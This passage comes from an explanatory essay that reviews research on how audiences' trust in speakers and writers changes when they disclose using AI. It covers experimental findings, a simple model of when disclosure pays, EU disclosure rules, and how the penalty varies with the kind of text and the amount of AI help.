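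If the true effects follow a bell curve with this average and spread, more than a quarter of settings would have a penalty of at least 0.5, and about a third would have no penalty or a benefit. So even though the average penalty is small, a particular speaker could face a large one.

The effect of disclosing AI use also varies across kinds of writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped with it. Webb-Davies describes research in which AI disclosures cut the click-through rate of advertisements by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement stressed the efficiency of machines. In an experiment with 433 people, covered in The Debrief's *AI-generated content*, an AI label made accurate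 science posts less credible and often made false ones more credible.

The size of the penalty also depends on what people are asked to judge. News readers mostly judge an article from an organisation they may already know, while Schilke and Reimann's participants judged a person whose own work was in question. Zhu and Molnar's very large penalty was for an email that its sender had not written at all. A speech is closer to the last two than to a news report, so the small average for news may underestimate the penalty for a speaker. Persuasion is a separate outcome from ratings, and *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that AI labels did not make policy messages less persuasive.

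Kim, Lee and Park also found, however, that the penalty for an AI label was larger when a person had written the text than when AI had. Researchers often put an AI label on human work to keep the content constant, as in the CDC experiment. If the pattern holds outside news, such experiments overstate the penalty presenters face for truthfully labelling AI text. Most of the evidence also comes from only a few countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the disclosure studies it cites used US, Dutch and UK samples.

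### Working out the choice

A presenter who cares only about the audience's trust can compare the certain cost of disclosure with the possible cost of exposure. Let A be the loss from admitting AI use, E the loss from exposure and p the chance of exposure if she says nothing. She should measure both losses from the rating she would get if nobody ever found out. Disclosure then pays when

p × E > A, or p > A / E

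Suppose, with invented numbers, that listeners would rate a presenter 5.5 out of 7 if they never learned she had used AI, 5.0 if she told them and 4.0 if someone exposed her. Disclosure lowers her rating by 0.5 points and exposure lowers it by 1.5, so disclosing gives her a higher expected rating when the chance of exposure is above one in three.

| Chance of exposure | Expected loss from silence | Loss from disclosure | Better for trust |
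|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.5 | Silence |
| 33.3% | 0.5 | 0.5 | No difference |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 | Disclosure |

For a single talk to strangers, the chance of exposure is probably low, given how poorly people detect AI. It adds up for someone who speaks often. If each talk carries an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in ten talks is about 40 per cent:

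1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

That is above the threshold in the example, so a lecturer or pastor who sees the same people every week might do better to disclose, even though a visiting speaker with the same habits would not. The calculation is rough, because a regular speaker who hides her AI use gets higher ratings until somebody finds out. But her listeners may then doubt all her earlier talks, which would make E larger than for a single speech.

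News of undisclosed AI use can also reach people who were never in the audience. Oliver spoke to a few dozen legislators, but the clip of his slip spread worldwide. If he had mentioned ChatGPT in his opening sentence, hardly anyone outside the chamber would have heard about it. Public figures, and anyone whose talks stay online, risk more from exposure than a manager who addresses a team meeting.

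Disclosing AI use lowers a presenter's rating less when the audience already half believes that AI wrote the speech, because silence no longer earns the full 5.5. Suppose silence earns 5.1 and the other two ratings stay the same. Disclosure then lowers the rating by only 0.1 points and exposure by 1.1, so the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. Some evidence for this comes from readers of research papers, who may be unusually alert to AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of abstracts without a disclosure speculated about where the text came from. A disclosure settled their suspicions and increased trustworthiness.

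Deciding when to disclose AI use is harder when a presenter wants both to persuade the audience and to keep its trust. In the CDC experiment, early disclosure mainly hurt the messages, while late disclosure hurt the agency. A doctor giving one talk to persuade parents to vaccinate their children may care most about the message. A health service that will need the same parents to believe it next year has more reason to protect its reputation.

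The formula also ignores what the presenter owes the audience, which on the breach view doesn't depend on p. And a presenter has options besides disclosure and silence. She could write the talk herself, or use AI only for tasks she would happily mention if asked.

### Where the rules decide

The law requires some presenters to disclose AI use. The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which the Act scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026. It requires organisations and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake, such as a realistic clone of a speaker's voice or face, to disclose that it is artificial. The rule also covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

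A minister who checks a chatbot's draft and delivers it in person would therefore seldom have to mention the chatbot, but a broadcaster that airs a cloned newsreader would have to tell its viewers. The rule doesn't cover wedding speeches because they are a personal, non-professional use. Prajod and colleagues add that the Act leaves most uses of AI in journalism to the news organisations' own policies.

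Some US states require disclaimers on political advertisements that use AI, and the consultants' foundation tested wording taken from those laws. The laws it drew on cover advertisements, not speeches, so a candidate in one of those states might need a disclaimer for a television spot with a synthetic voice but not for reading a chatbot-written speech at a rally.

Universities, employers and conference organisers can set stricter rules. Schilke and Reimann warn that under an unenforced disclosure rule, only those who obey it take the penalty. They have suggested AI detectors as one means of enforcement, which Glessmer calls questionable, and a detector could wrongly flag a speaker who wrote every word herself. Organisers could instead ask speakers to keep their drafts, or include a line about AI in every speaker's introduction, so that disclosure doesn't single anyone out.

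## Why trust falls, and whether the effect will fade

Audiences usually rate a presenter lower after learning that she used AI, but the rating doesn't show why. They may think she was lazy, didn't mean what she said or couldn't have written it herself, or they may believe that people in her position shouldn't use AI. The reason affects how long the penalty is likely to last. An objection based on custom could fade in a few years as people get used to AI. But the suspicion of laziness may last, because if anyone can generate a thoughtful speech in a minute, giving one may never again show that the speaker put effort into it.

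### Four explanations

| Explanation | What the listener concludes | What should reduce the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing effort | She took the easy way out | Signs that she worked hard on the talk anyway |
| Doubtful sincerity | The words may not express what she thinks or feels | Reason to believe that the thoughts and feelings are hers |
| Doubtful competence | She couldn't do it herself, or can't tell whether the AI got it right | Proof of skill, such as good answers to questions |
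| Breach of a norm (lack of legitimacy) | People in her position aren't supposed to do this | AI use becoming ordinary or officially accepted |

If listeners care only about effort, a speaker who spends ten hours revising a chatbot's draft should lose very little trust, while one who reads out a hired writer's speech unrevised should lose a lot. If they mainly doubt the speaker's competence, a celebrated lecturer should lose less trust than a beginner. If AI use breaks a norm, the loss of trust should be smallest in professions where everyone uses AI, even if using it takes little work.

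People often read effort as a sign of care, so effort and sincerity are hard to separate. Claessens, Veitch and Everett reached this conclusion after six studies with 3,935 British participants, according to a University of Kent summary. Participants thought that people who handed tasks to AI cared less about the tasks and were less authentic. The researchers think this is a large part of why saving effort looks bad. People who used AI made a worse impression even when they were honest about it and gave good reasons.

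### What a careful speech shows

Economists call an action a costly signal if it reveals a trait because people without that trait would find the action more burdensome. In 1973 Michael Spence applied the idea to education. A degree can show employers that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, because less able people find one harder to earn. A carefully written speech can similarly show that a speaker cares about the audience, because an indifferent speaker is less willing to spend evenings writing it.

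Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a speaker is as likely to care about the audience as not. Without AI, 80 per cent of caring speakers and 20 per cent of indifferent ones would write a careful speech. After hearing one, the listener should put the chance that the speaker cares at 80 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Now suppose AI lets 90 per cent of both kinds of speaker produce an equally careful speech:

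(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

The speech may be as good as ever, but the listener can no longer judge from it whether the speaker cares. This also hurts caring speakers who still write without AI, because she can't tell their speeches from those written with it.

Something similar has happened on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs by sending a written proposal and a price. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely each proposal for coding work matched the job advertised. Before chatbots became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job successfully, so employers had good reason to value it. Once AI writing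 tools had spread, employers gave tailoring far less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the work.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after the site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't see who had used it. Employers who had hired recently changed their behaviour more than others, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

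The employers began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which reflect past jobs and are harder to fake, although this may make it harder for newcomers to get started. Similarly, a pastor who had visited the sick for ten years could fall back on his record, but a new pastor could not. Most applicants sent the tool's letters with little or no editing, but the same worker tended to get more job offers when they spent longer revising.

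The two studies used the same website, so they don't confirm each other independently, and they concern ability more than care. Employers also had money at stake and received about 50 applications for a typical job, so they could easily notice that everyone's letters had improved. By contrast, audiences hear one speech at a time and seldom find out whether it misled them about the speaker. This may help explain why Zhu and Molnar's readers still treated an unlabelled email as if a person had written it.

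### What people mark down

*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (Rae, 2024) is an early test of how AI labels affect judgements. Each of the 1,641 participants saw three short texts, which were news stories, health articles, travel descriptions or jokes, depending on the group. People had written all of them, but one had an ordinary byline, one was labelled "with AI assistance" and one was labelled as AI-generated.

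| Average rating (1 to 5) | Person | Person with AI assistance | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's qualifications | 3.34 | 3.26 | 3.23 |
| Effort put into the text (excluding jokes) | 3.24 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Satisfaction with the text | 3.36 | 3.30 | 3.27 |

The labels made no measurable difference to how trustworthy, original or well presented the texts seemed. So they hurt views of the creator more than views of the content, although the drop was only about a tenth of a point and the overall result for effort narrowly missed statistical significance. Only a third of participants correctly identified the creator as what differed between the texts, so many may have overlooked the labels.

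Some participants doubted the creator's competence. One wrote that AI assistance meant "John Doe isn't a very competent writer". But participants disagreed about AI's own competence. Those who mentioned accuracy mostly expected AI-assisted texts to be less accurate than usual, but fully AI-generated ones to be more accurate, because they thought of computers as good with facts. Rae didn't ask whether the creators seemed sincere or had broken any norm, so the experiment can't show whether those explanations matter more than doubts about competence.

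Later studies asked about moral judgements as well as effort and skill. *A Costly Co-Pilot?*, which covers four studies with 1,219 people in three countries, found large effects on these judgements. Participants thought people who used AI for a task had worse moral character, were less attractive work partners and deserved the result less. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* attributes this to how little effort the AI users seemed to have made.

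Readers give several reasons for their reactions. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 103 comments concerned a lack of human effort and agency. One reader complained that a writer who had used AI for 70 per cent of a text had made "barely any effort to proofread". Others thought AI-written messages were insincere or unsuitable for an emotional occasion.

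Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, found that participants considered employees who got help from AI lazier, less diligent and less competent than those who got help from other sources. Those sources included colleagues and ordinary software, according to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, the published account of this research, covers four experiments with 4,439 participants. A colleague's help saves work too, so effort alone doesn't seem to explain why people judge AI help more harshly. AI seems to carry an extra stigma, which fits the norm explanation, but participants may have assumed that a chatbot does much more of the work than a colleague would.

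Doubts about competence may matter more when an audience depends on the presenter's expertise. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 US adults advertisements for fictional family doctors. Each advertisement said that the doctor either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or never did. Participants considered the AI users less competent (d of about 0.5) and less warm (about 0.4), and were less willing to make an appointment with them. These differences may be inflated, because a promise never to use AI could itself appeal to patients who distrust it.

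Ratings like these don't identify the cause very well. A participant who dislikes AI may rate its user low on skill, effort and warmth alike, which would seem to support every explanation. Researchers could learn more by varying effort separately from AI use. Fang and colleagues did this in their descriptions of AI-assisted writing, and found that the writer's effort made no notable difference to whether people thought disclosure was necessary. This is weak evidence against the effort explanation, but they didn't ask how much participants trusted the writer.

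### Testing the legitimacy explanation

Schilke and Reimann attributed the trust penalty in their 13 experiments mainly to a loss of legitimacy. This doesn't explain why people think AI use is improper, so in their follow-up in *Social Psychology Quarterly* they divide legitimacy into three parts. Cognitive legitimacy means people see a practice as normal and take it for granted. Pragmatic legitimacy means they think the person is useful and doing the job properly. Moral legitimacy means they think the person is doing the right thing, and doing it sincerely.

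In the first study, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. The 76 who had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate read a definition of each kind of legitimacy and wrote about how her behaviour might violate it. ChatGPT then scored every answer from 1 to 10 for three themes: typicality (whether her way of working was normal), commitment (whether she was dedicated to her job) and authenticity (whether she was genuine). The researchers checked its work.

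| Question about | Typicality | Commitment | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive legitimacy | 5.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Pragmatic legitimacy | 2.3 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Moral legitimacy | 2.1 | 3.3 | 7.9 |

Most answers to each question were the ones the researchers expected, partly because of how the questions were worded. The researchers had defined cognitive legitimacy as being "common practice" and moral legitimacy partly as sincerity, so it is not surprising that people wrote about those things. The other 54 people, more than 40 per cent of the sample, had no concerns and answered none of these questions.

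In the second study, the 94 people who read a managing director's letter dismissing a warehouse worker also rated how typical, committed and authentic the director was. Schilke and Reimann then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of disclosure's effect on trust passed through these perceptions. The method multiplies the change that disclosure causes in, say, perceived commitment by the strength of the link between perceived commitment and trust.

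When the researchers analysed each factor separately, typicality accounted for a fall in trust of 0.37, authenticity for 0.52 and commitment for 0.63. When they analysed all three together, typicality had almost no independent link with trust, so commitment and authenticity accounted for the effect. The margins of error overlap too much to show which of those two mattered more.

Trust fell by 0.43 points in total, less than commitment alone accounts for. If the figures are on the same scale, people who thought the director equally committed would have trusted him about 0.2 points more after learning about ChatGPT. They may have given him some credit for openness, but the difference could easily be due to chance in such a small experiment.

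Commitment is close to what other researchers call effort, and authenticity is close to sincerity. The follow-up therefore supports those two explanations more directly than it does the idea that people distrust AI use just because it is unusual. Schilke and Reimann think the unusual practice puts people on alert, and that they then question the user's commitment and authenticity. A further experiment showed a similar pattern.

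The researchers acknowledge that the order is uncertain, because they measured the three judgements but didn't vary them separately. A participant might distrust the director first and then describe his methods as odd. They also left competence out of the main analysis because AI could make a manager seem either more capable or too dependent on it. A dismissal letter probably raises more doubts about sincerity than a sales briefing would.

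### What each explanation predicts

If AI use raises doubts because it is unusual, it should do so less often as more people use AI. Schilke and Reimann expect that audiences may then stop asking whether a presenter is committed or sincere, even if they would have doubts if they thought about it. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2025) provides indirect support. Participants considering workplace decisions generally expected more regret after choosing AI over a human, but the difference was smaller when AI was the usual choice. However, they were judging their own decisions, and people may forgive themselves for following the crowd more readily than they forgive a speaker for doing the same.

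Under the competence explanation, the penalty could also shrink if audiences come to see using AI well as a skill. In *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust*, Zhang, Geng and Qi (2026) asked 406 Chinese students about a real classmate who used AI. Students had slightly less trust in classmates who relied heavily on AI (a correlation of −0.19), but this direct link was not statistically significant for classmates who seemed to understand AI well. Unlike in most studies, the participants knew the people they were judging. The study doesn't show that AI use caused the distrust, since students may be quicker to notice heavy AI use by someone they already dislike.

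Doubts about a speaker's sincerity may or may not fade. People accept a greeting card with a printed verse because the sender chose and signed it, and they may come to accept a chatbot's phrasing for the same reason. But however common chatbots become, a listener who wants to know what a speaker feels will still have to decide whether the words are evidence of it.

The effort explanation predicts a partial recovery in trust. Suppose that caring and indifferent speakers are equally common, and that at first 30 per cent of the caring ones and 70 per cent of the indifferent ones use AI. A listener who learns that a speaker used AI should then put the chance that she cares at 30 per cent. Once 90 per cent of both groups use AI, that figure rises to 50 per cent, because using AI no longer suggests indifference. It can't return to the 80 per cent that a careful handwritten speech earned, because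 an AI-assisted speech provides no evidence of care.

| | Careful speech, no label | Careful speech, AI label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners don't suspect AI | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Nearly everyone uses AI, and listeners assume it | 50% | 50% | None |

The gap closed mostly because listeners thought less of speakers whose work carried no label. A researcher who tracked only the gap would report that the disclosure penalty had disappeared. To find out whether trust has recovered, researchers also need to track the ratings of unlabelled speeches and of speeches the audience knows a person wrote.

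### What has happened so far

No published study appears to have followed the same audience's trust in AI-assisted presenters over time. The closest is *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people about AI in three rounds. Participants came to see AI as more reliable and as a more legitimate professional tool, but by the last round they were slightly less accepting of private use. The rounds had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, so at least 15 people in the second round were new. The survey also measured participants' views of AI, not their trust in people who used it.

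The Pew and Verasight polls can't show a trend either, so the remaining evidence about change comes from comparing kinds of people, or experiments from different years.

In Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments, people who liked technology still penalized AI use, but less than others did. In Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment, participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did. If familiarity makes people more lenient, the penalty should shrink as more people use AI. But those who already use AI may have been more lenient before they started. Someone who starts using it only because her employer requires it may still disapprove of using it to write a eulogy.

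The effect may not fade as younger generations replace older ones, either. In the experiment with family doctors, Reis and colleagues found that participants under 45 penalised AI use more than older ones on almost every measure. Pew similarly found younger adults more negative about AI-made art, while *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that demographic differences mattered little in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. Reis and colleagues hadn't planned their age comparison, so it needs confirmation, and a single survey can't show whether people under 45 will keep their views as they get older.

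Readers were already giving lower ratings to writing they believed was automated before ChatGPT existed. Andreas Graefe and Nina Bohlken's 2020 meta-analysis combined 12 studies of automated news with 4,473 participants. Overall, readers found automated and human-written articles equally credible, but in experiments that varied the label, they gave higher ratings when they believed a person had written the article. Dibia describes research in which readers preferred articles declared to be human-written, even though readers who didn't know the source had rated the computer's articles more credible.

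Kim, Lee and Park's 2026 meta-analysis again found a small penalty for AI labels on news, but the technology had changed in the six years since the earlier finding. Automated news before 2020 mostly meant software filling in templates with sports results or company earnings, which raised few questions about anyone's sincerity. The average penalty could have stayed similar because people became less prejudiced against machines in general but more concerned about what chatbots now write.

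In March 2023, Raj, Berg and Seamans reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on how people rated creative or descriptive writing. After 16 experiments on creative writing, the same team reported that disclosure consistently lowered ratings, by an average of 6.2 per cent according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The change is probably due more to larger samples and different texts than to a shift in public opinion. Perceived authenticity partly explained the penalty, and several attempts to reduce it failed (*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*). The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, and *The authenticity penalty* (2026) describes the effect as persisting throughout, with no sign that people got used to AI writing.

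However, Reis and colleagues found a clear penalty in a more recent experiment, using data collected in November 2025. In an experiment in March and April 2026, the software company Atlassian had 961 US office workers judge the same email from an imaginary colleague. Its report, *new research shows honesty about ai use at work is backfiring*, concludes that admitting AI use still counts against people. Atlassian recommends that leaders use AI visibly, but it sells workplace software and so has a commercial interest in that advice.

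*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) reports an experiment with 997 participants in which an AI byline shown from the start did not significantly lower credibility ratings. Ratings fell only when readers learned later that the outlet had concealed its use of AI. The results are preliminary, and studies of news have tended to find small penalties anyway. If other audiences start to react in the same way, presenters may lose trust only when they are found to have hidden their use of AI.

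## How the amount of help and the occasion change the judgement

Most experiments on disclosure compare some AI use with none, so they can't test the delegation view's prediction that the penalty depends on the task and the occasion. A few researchers have varied how much AI contributed or what the text was for, and their results mostly fit that prediction. But nearly all of them studied written messages, so the results may not apply to talks.

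### Six kinds of writing

For *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues gave 261 people in Japan four short texts each from a set of 18. The set had three texts for each of six purposes, ranging from an encyclopedia entry about an animal to a letter encouraging a friend in hospital. Participants rated the imaginary author, then read that AI had written or edited a percentage of the text, chosen at random from 0 to 100. They saw those sentences highlighted and rated the author again. GPT-4o had actually written every text, so real differences between human and AI sentences can't explain the results.

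Participants rated trustworthiness, caring and competence with questions from McCroskey and Teven's scales, and likability with a separate set. Ratings generally fell after disclosure, and fell further as the stated share of AI rose. The table compares the change for each purpose with the change for descriptive texts, such as the encyclopedia entry. The figures are in points per question on a seven-point scale, calculated from the published model. A minus sign means ratings fell further than for descriptive texts, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

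| Purpose of the text | Trustworthiness | Caring | Competence | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interact (letters and emails to friends, thanks) | −0.33* | −0.51* | +0.31* | −0.54* |
| Persuade | +0.01 | −0.18 | +0.25* | +0.03 |
| Reflect on one's own life | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.13 | −0.16 |
| Explore an idea | +0.09 | +0.27* | +0.04 | +0.20 |
| Imagine (fiction and poetry) | +0.18 | +0.07 | +0.22* | −0.01 |

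Personal letters did worst on every measure except competence. AI use reduced the perceived competence of letter writers less than that of people writing descriptive texts, although the researchers suggest that it made letter writers seem more competent. Participants' comments suggest that the drop was smaller because someone writing to a friend in hospital mainly has to care, while the author of an encyclopedia entry about an animal has to know about it. Of the 144 comments that doubted the author's credibility or expertise, 76 concerned descriptive or exploratory texts and only 7 concerned personal letters.

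For the personal letters, 29 comments said that AI was out of place and 22 said that human warmth was lacking. For the descriptive texts, the figures were 4 and 7. One participant, who read that AI had contributed 30 per cent of the hospital letter, "just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice". This fits Weirich's argument that part of the comfort of a message comes from the thought behind it.

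The result for persuasive texts is harder to interpret because they included a campaign speech, a comment on a news article and a letter of apology. An apology is also a personal message, and one participant doubted its sincerity after reading that AI had contributed only 10 per cent. The researchers don't report the speech separately, so reactions to the three texts could have been very different despite the single average.

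Participants who considered themselves good at using AI, recognising it or resisting its influence tended to lower their ratings less, especially when AI had done a large share of the work. Some were impressed by what AI could do. But this AI literacy affected ratings less than the kind of text did. People who rate their own AI skills highly may also just like AI more.

Nakano and colleagues also conclude that AI use does less damage when readers can still see the author's effort. They suggest that writing software could show a text's editing history or mark who wrote which parts. The evidence is indirect, because they varied AI's share and not the author's effort. Of the 103 comments about missing effort, 77 were about texts in which AI's share was at least half. Of the 183 comments in which readers described AI as appropriate help or saw no reason to change their rating, 125 were about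 texts with a smaller share. A speaker can't easily show her drafts to an audience, but a story only she could tell might also let them see her effort.

Participants rated the same author twice, with only the news about AI in between, which probably encouraged them to change their answers. This may have exaggerated the overall fall in ratings, but it doesn't explain why ratings fell most for personal letters. In the studies by Claessens and colleagues, British participants also judged AI use more harshly for personal messages. One of their tests, described by the University of Guelph, presented AI use in the most favourable way: the user asked AI for ideas and feedback, didn't copy its text and was open about the process. For love letters, vows and apologies, participants still thought the user was less moral, warm and authentic than someone who hadn't used AI. For computer code and recipes,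 they thought the user had made less effort but was no less warm or moral.

### From light editing to full drafting

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 US professionals to study how employees judge managers who use AI for email (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*). Each participant considered one of eight versions of an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The sender was either the participant or their supervisor, and AI's role ranged from light editing to writing most of the email from a short prompt. Highlighting showed participants which passages AI had written or edited (USC Marshall, *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*).

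The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83 per cent of participants considered a supervisor sincere when AI had helped only a little with an email, compared with between 40 and 52 per cent when it had helped a lot. The share who found the message professional fell from 95 per cent to around 70. Yet participants thought the heavily assisted emails were at least as effective as the others, and most said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI this way. One respondent, quoted by HR Dive, objected to a manager using AI to praise a team and then ask for more work: "you could not even be bothered to write the praise/request yourself".

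Participants judged their own AI use more leniently than a manager's. Cardon thinks this is because people assume that they would check an email and make it sound like themselves, but that a manager wouldn't take the time.

An earlier study by the same researchers, Coman and Cardon's *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, found milder reactions. In it, 887 working adults judged three types of message and generally viewed the AI-generated ones favourably, whether or not they knew AI had written them.

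Cardon says that light editing carries "almost no penalty". Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins seem to contradict him in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, where they report that both AI-assisted and fully AI-written messages reduced trust in the writer. Their 547 participants read a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, either as a work email or as a social media post. They then learned how JT had written it and rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

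| What participants learned | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it without AI | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT partly wrote it, using AI to refine and present their thoughts | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI wrote it without JT's help or oversight | 4.11 | 4.15 |

AI assistance reduced trust almost entirely in the social media post, where trust fell by 0.79 points (d of about 0.7). In the work email it fell by only 0.15 points (d of about 0.16), which could be due to chance, although the 95 per cent confidence interval for d, from about −0.13 to 0.44, leaves a modest drop possible. When AI wrote the entire text, trust fell by about 1.4 points in both settings (d of about 1.1). The two studies therefore agree fairly well about work email, and the apparent conflict comes from averaging the email with the post.

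Other differences in design make a close comparison difficult. Sahebi and colleagues had a group who read that JT had used no AI, whereas accounts of Cardon and Coman's survey mention only low, medium and high assistance. Without a no-AI version for comparison, the 83 per cent shows that people still thought well of the supervisor, but not whether light editing lowered their opinion.

The most extreme conditions also differed. Cardon and Coman's supervisor at least gave the AI a prompt, while JT contributed nothing. Cardon and Coman asked about praise from a boss, which people may want to be personal. They reported the percentage who agreed that the boss was sincere, which can drop sharply even if many people move only from slight agreement to neutral. They also used different versions of the email, so the wording may explain some of the fall. Sahebi and colleagues kept each message the same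 and changed only what participants learned about its author.

Sahebi and colleagues think AI help hurt the social media post more than the email because people use social media for personal expression, while at work they see AI as a useful tool. The post was also more informal than the email, and help with a casual remark may seem odder than help with a professional message.

Almost one in five participants in the assisted group failed a question about who had written the message, mostly because they thought JT had written it alone. A live audience might overlook a brief mention of AI just as easily. The main results didn't change when the analysis included everyone who failed the question.

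These participants were also poor at predicting their own reactions. They rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.4 out of 7 on average, and expected a disclosure to leave their view of a text almost unchanged. Pew's respondents, by contrast, mostly expected to think less of a candidate. Pew asked about a politician's speech, while the wording "a text" may have made these participants think of something routine.

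### Wording and ideas

AI editing can even make a text more popular with readers who know about the editing. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar and colleagues showed 69 people with machine-learning expertise three versions of research summaries. Researchers had written the first for their own papers before ChatGPT's release, an AI model had edited that version to produce the second, and the same model had written the third from the full paper. About half the participants knew which version was which, and the others had to guess.

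Participants who knew each summary's origin chose the AI-edited version as their favourite 55 per cent of the time, while those who were guessing had no clear preference. On a trust scale from −2 to 2, participants who knew the origins gave the edited summaries an average of 0.83, the human ones 0.78 and the fully AI-written ones 0.54. The guessers' averages were all between 0.28 and 0.51, too close to neutral to show that they trusted any version. Ratings mostly differed little between versions, so people's choices show the preference for edited text more clearly than their trust scores do.

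Participants who had to guess whether AI was involved looked for signs of it, while those who were told paid more attention to the evidence in the summary. One guesser thought a summary written by people came from "a non-english speaker" or an AI. Disclosure may have increased trust because readers no longer looked for these signs. But the survey had made the guessers think about AI by asking about it, so the experiment compares disclosure with suspicion, not with the usual case in which nobody mentions AI. Readers also want a research summary to be clear and accurate, and few care what its author felt while writing it.

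Researchers also distinguish between wording and ideas when judging what to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists for *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*. On average, respondents thought disclosure was rarely necessary when AI was used to make a paper more readable, sometimes necessary when it was used to translate or draft parts of the paper, and usually necessary when it was used to propose hypotheses or develop a theoretical framework. For every task, they thought disclosure was less necessary when a person had closely supervised the AI. In practice, authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code, perhaps because these uses are the easiest to admit.

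Participants in the study by Fang and colleagues also cared about how AI had contributed. Among those taking the reader's side, the odds of calling disclosure necessary were about two and a half times as high when the writer had used AI's text with few changes as when the writer had only consulted AI. The odds roughly doubled when the writer couldn't have produced something similar without AI. A speaker who reads out a chatbot's draft would therefore face more demand for disclosure than one who asks it for counterarguments and then writes her own speech.

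The finding that a text's purpose made no overall difference seems to conflict with the Japanese study. But that finding came from questions about texts such as cover letters, tutorials and stories, and none about condolences or apologies, where AI use tends to do the most damage. The questions were also about whether disclosure was necessary, not what people thought of the writer.

### When a speaker needs the help

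Fang and colleagues' results are awkward for people who depend on AI to be understood, because readers would most want disclosure from speakers like them, such as a scientist who couldn't have written her talk in English without help. Participants with less confidence in their own writing were also more likely to consider disclosure necessary, although the researchers treat this result as exploratory. The study excluded people with reading disabilities, so it doesn't include the views of some people who rely most on such tools.

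There is little direct evidence on whether audiences make allowances for a language barrier or a disability. The closest evidence comes from *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023), which reports three experiments with imagined conflicts between colleagues. Using AI tools made an apology seem less genuine and reduced people's willingness to forgive, and admitting the AI use didn't help. However, someone who chose only one of three available tools seemed as genuine as someone who used none. Limited help may be acceptable even in an apology, though the published summary includes no comparison between people who needed the tools and people who didn't.

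Nakano and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that non-native speakers might win sympathy by explaining that they used AI to overcome a language barrier. In Claessens and colleagues' studies, good reasons for using AI did not remove the penalty, so an explanation may help only partly. Sahebi and colleagues argue that the penalty is especially unfair to people with language or access needs. They also warn that someone could falsely accuse a speaker of using AI to discredit her.

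The disclosure penalty is also a misleading measure of what these speakers lose or gain. It compares an AI-assisted speech with the same speech from someone who needed no help, but a speaker with limited English can't give that speech alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that listeners would rate her 4.5 out of 7 if she spoke unaided and they struggled to follow. With a clear AI-assisted speech, they would rate her 5.3 if they didn't know about the AI and 4.9 if they did. The penalty in an experiment that varied only the disclosure would be 0.4 points, yet she would still gain 0.4 by using AI and saying so. Coman and Cardon point to research in which writing errors lowered trust in the sender, so working unaided can reduce trust too.

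None of these studies tested speakers with accents or stage fright. A chatbot can help a speaker with an accent by replacing words she finds hard to pronounce or putting her main points on a slide. A nervous speaker may need practice more than a script, and if she rehearses with AI, the ideas and words are still her own. On the delegation view, neither kind of help should damage trust much.

Researchers could test this by showing three groups the same filmed speech by a woman with a strong accent. They would tell the first group that she had used no AI, the second that she had used it, and the third that she had used it because English was her third language. Comparing the last two groups would show how much the reason matters. Similar experiments could cover speakers with dyslexia, a stammer or severe stage fright.

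### A business update, a campaign speech and a eulogy

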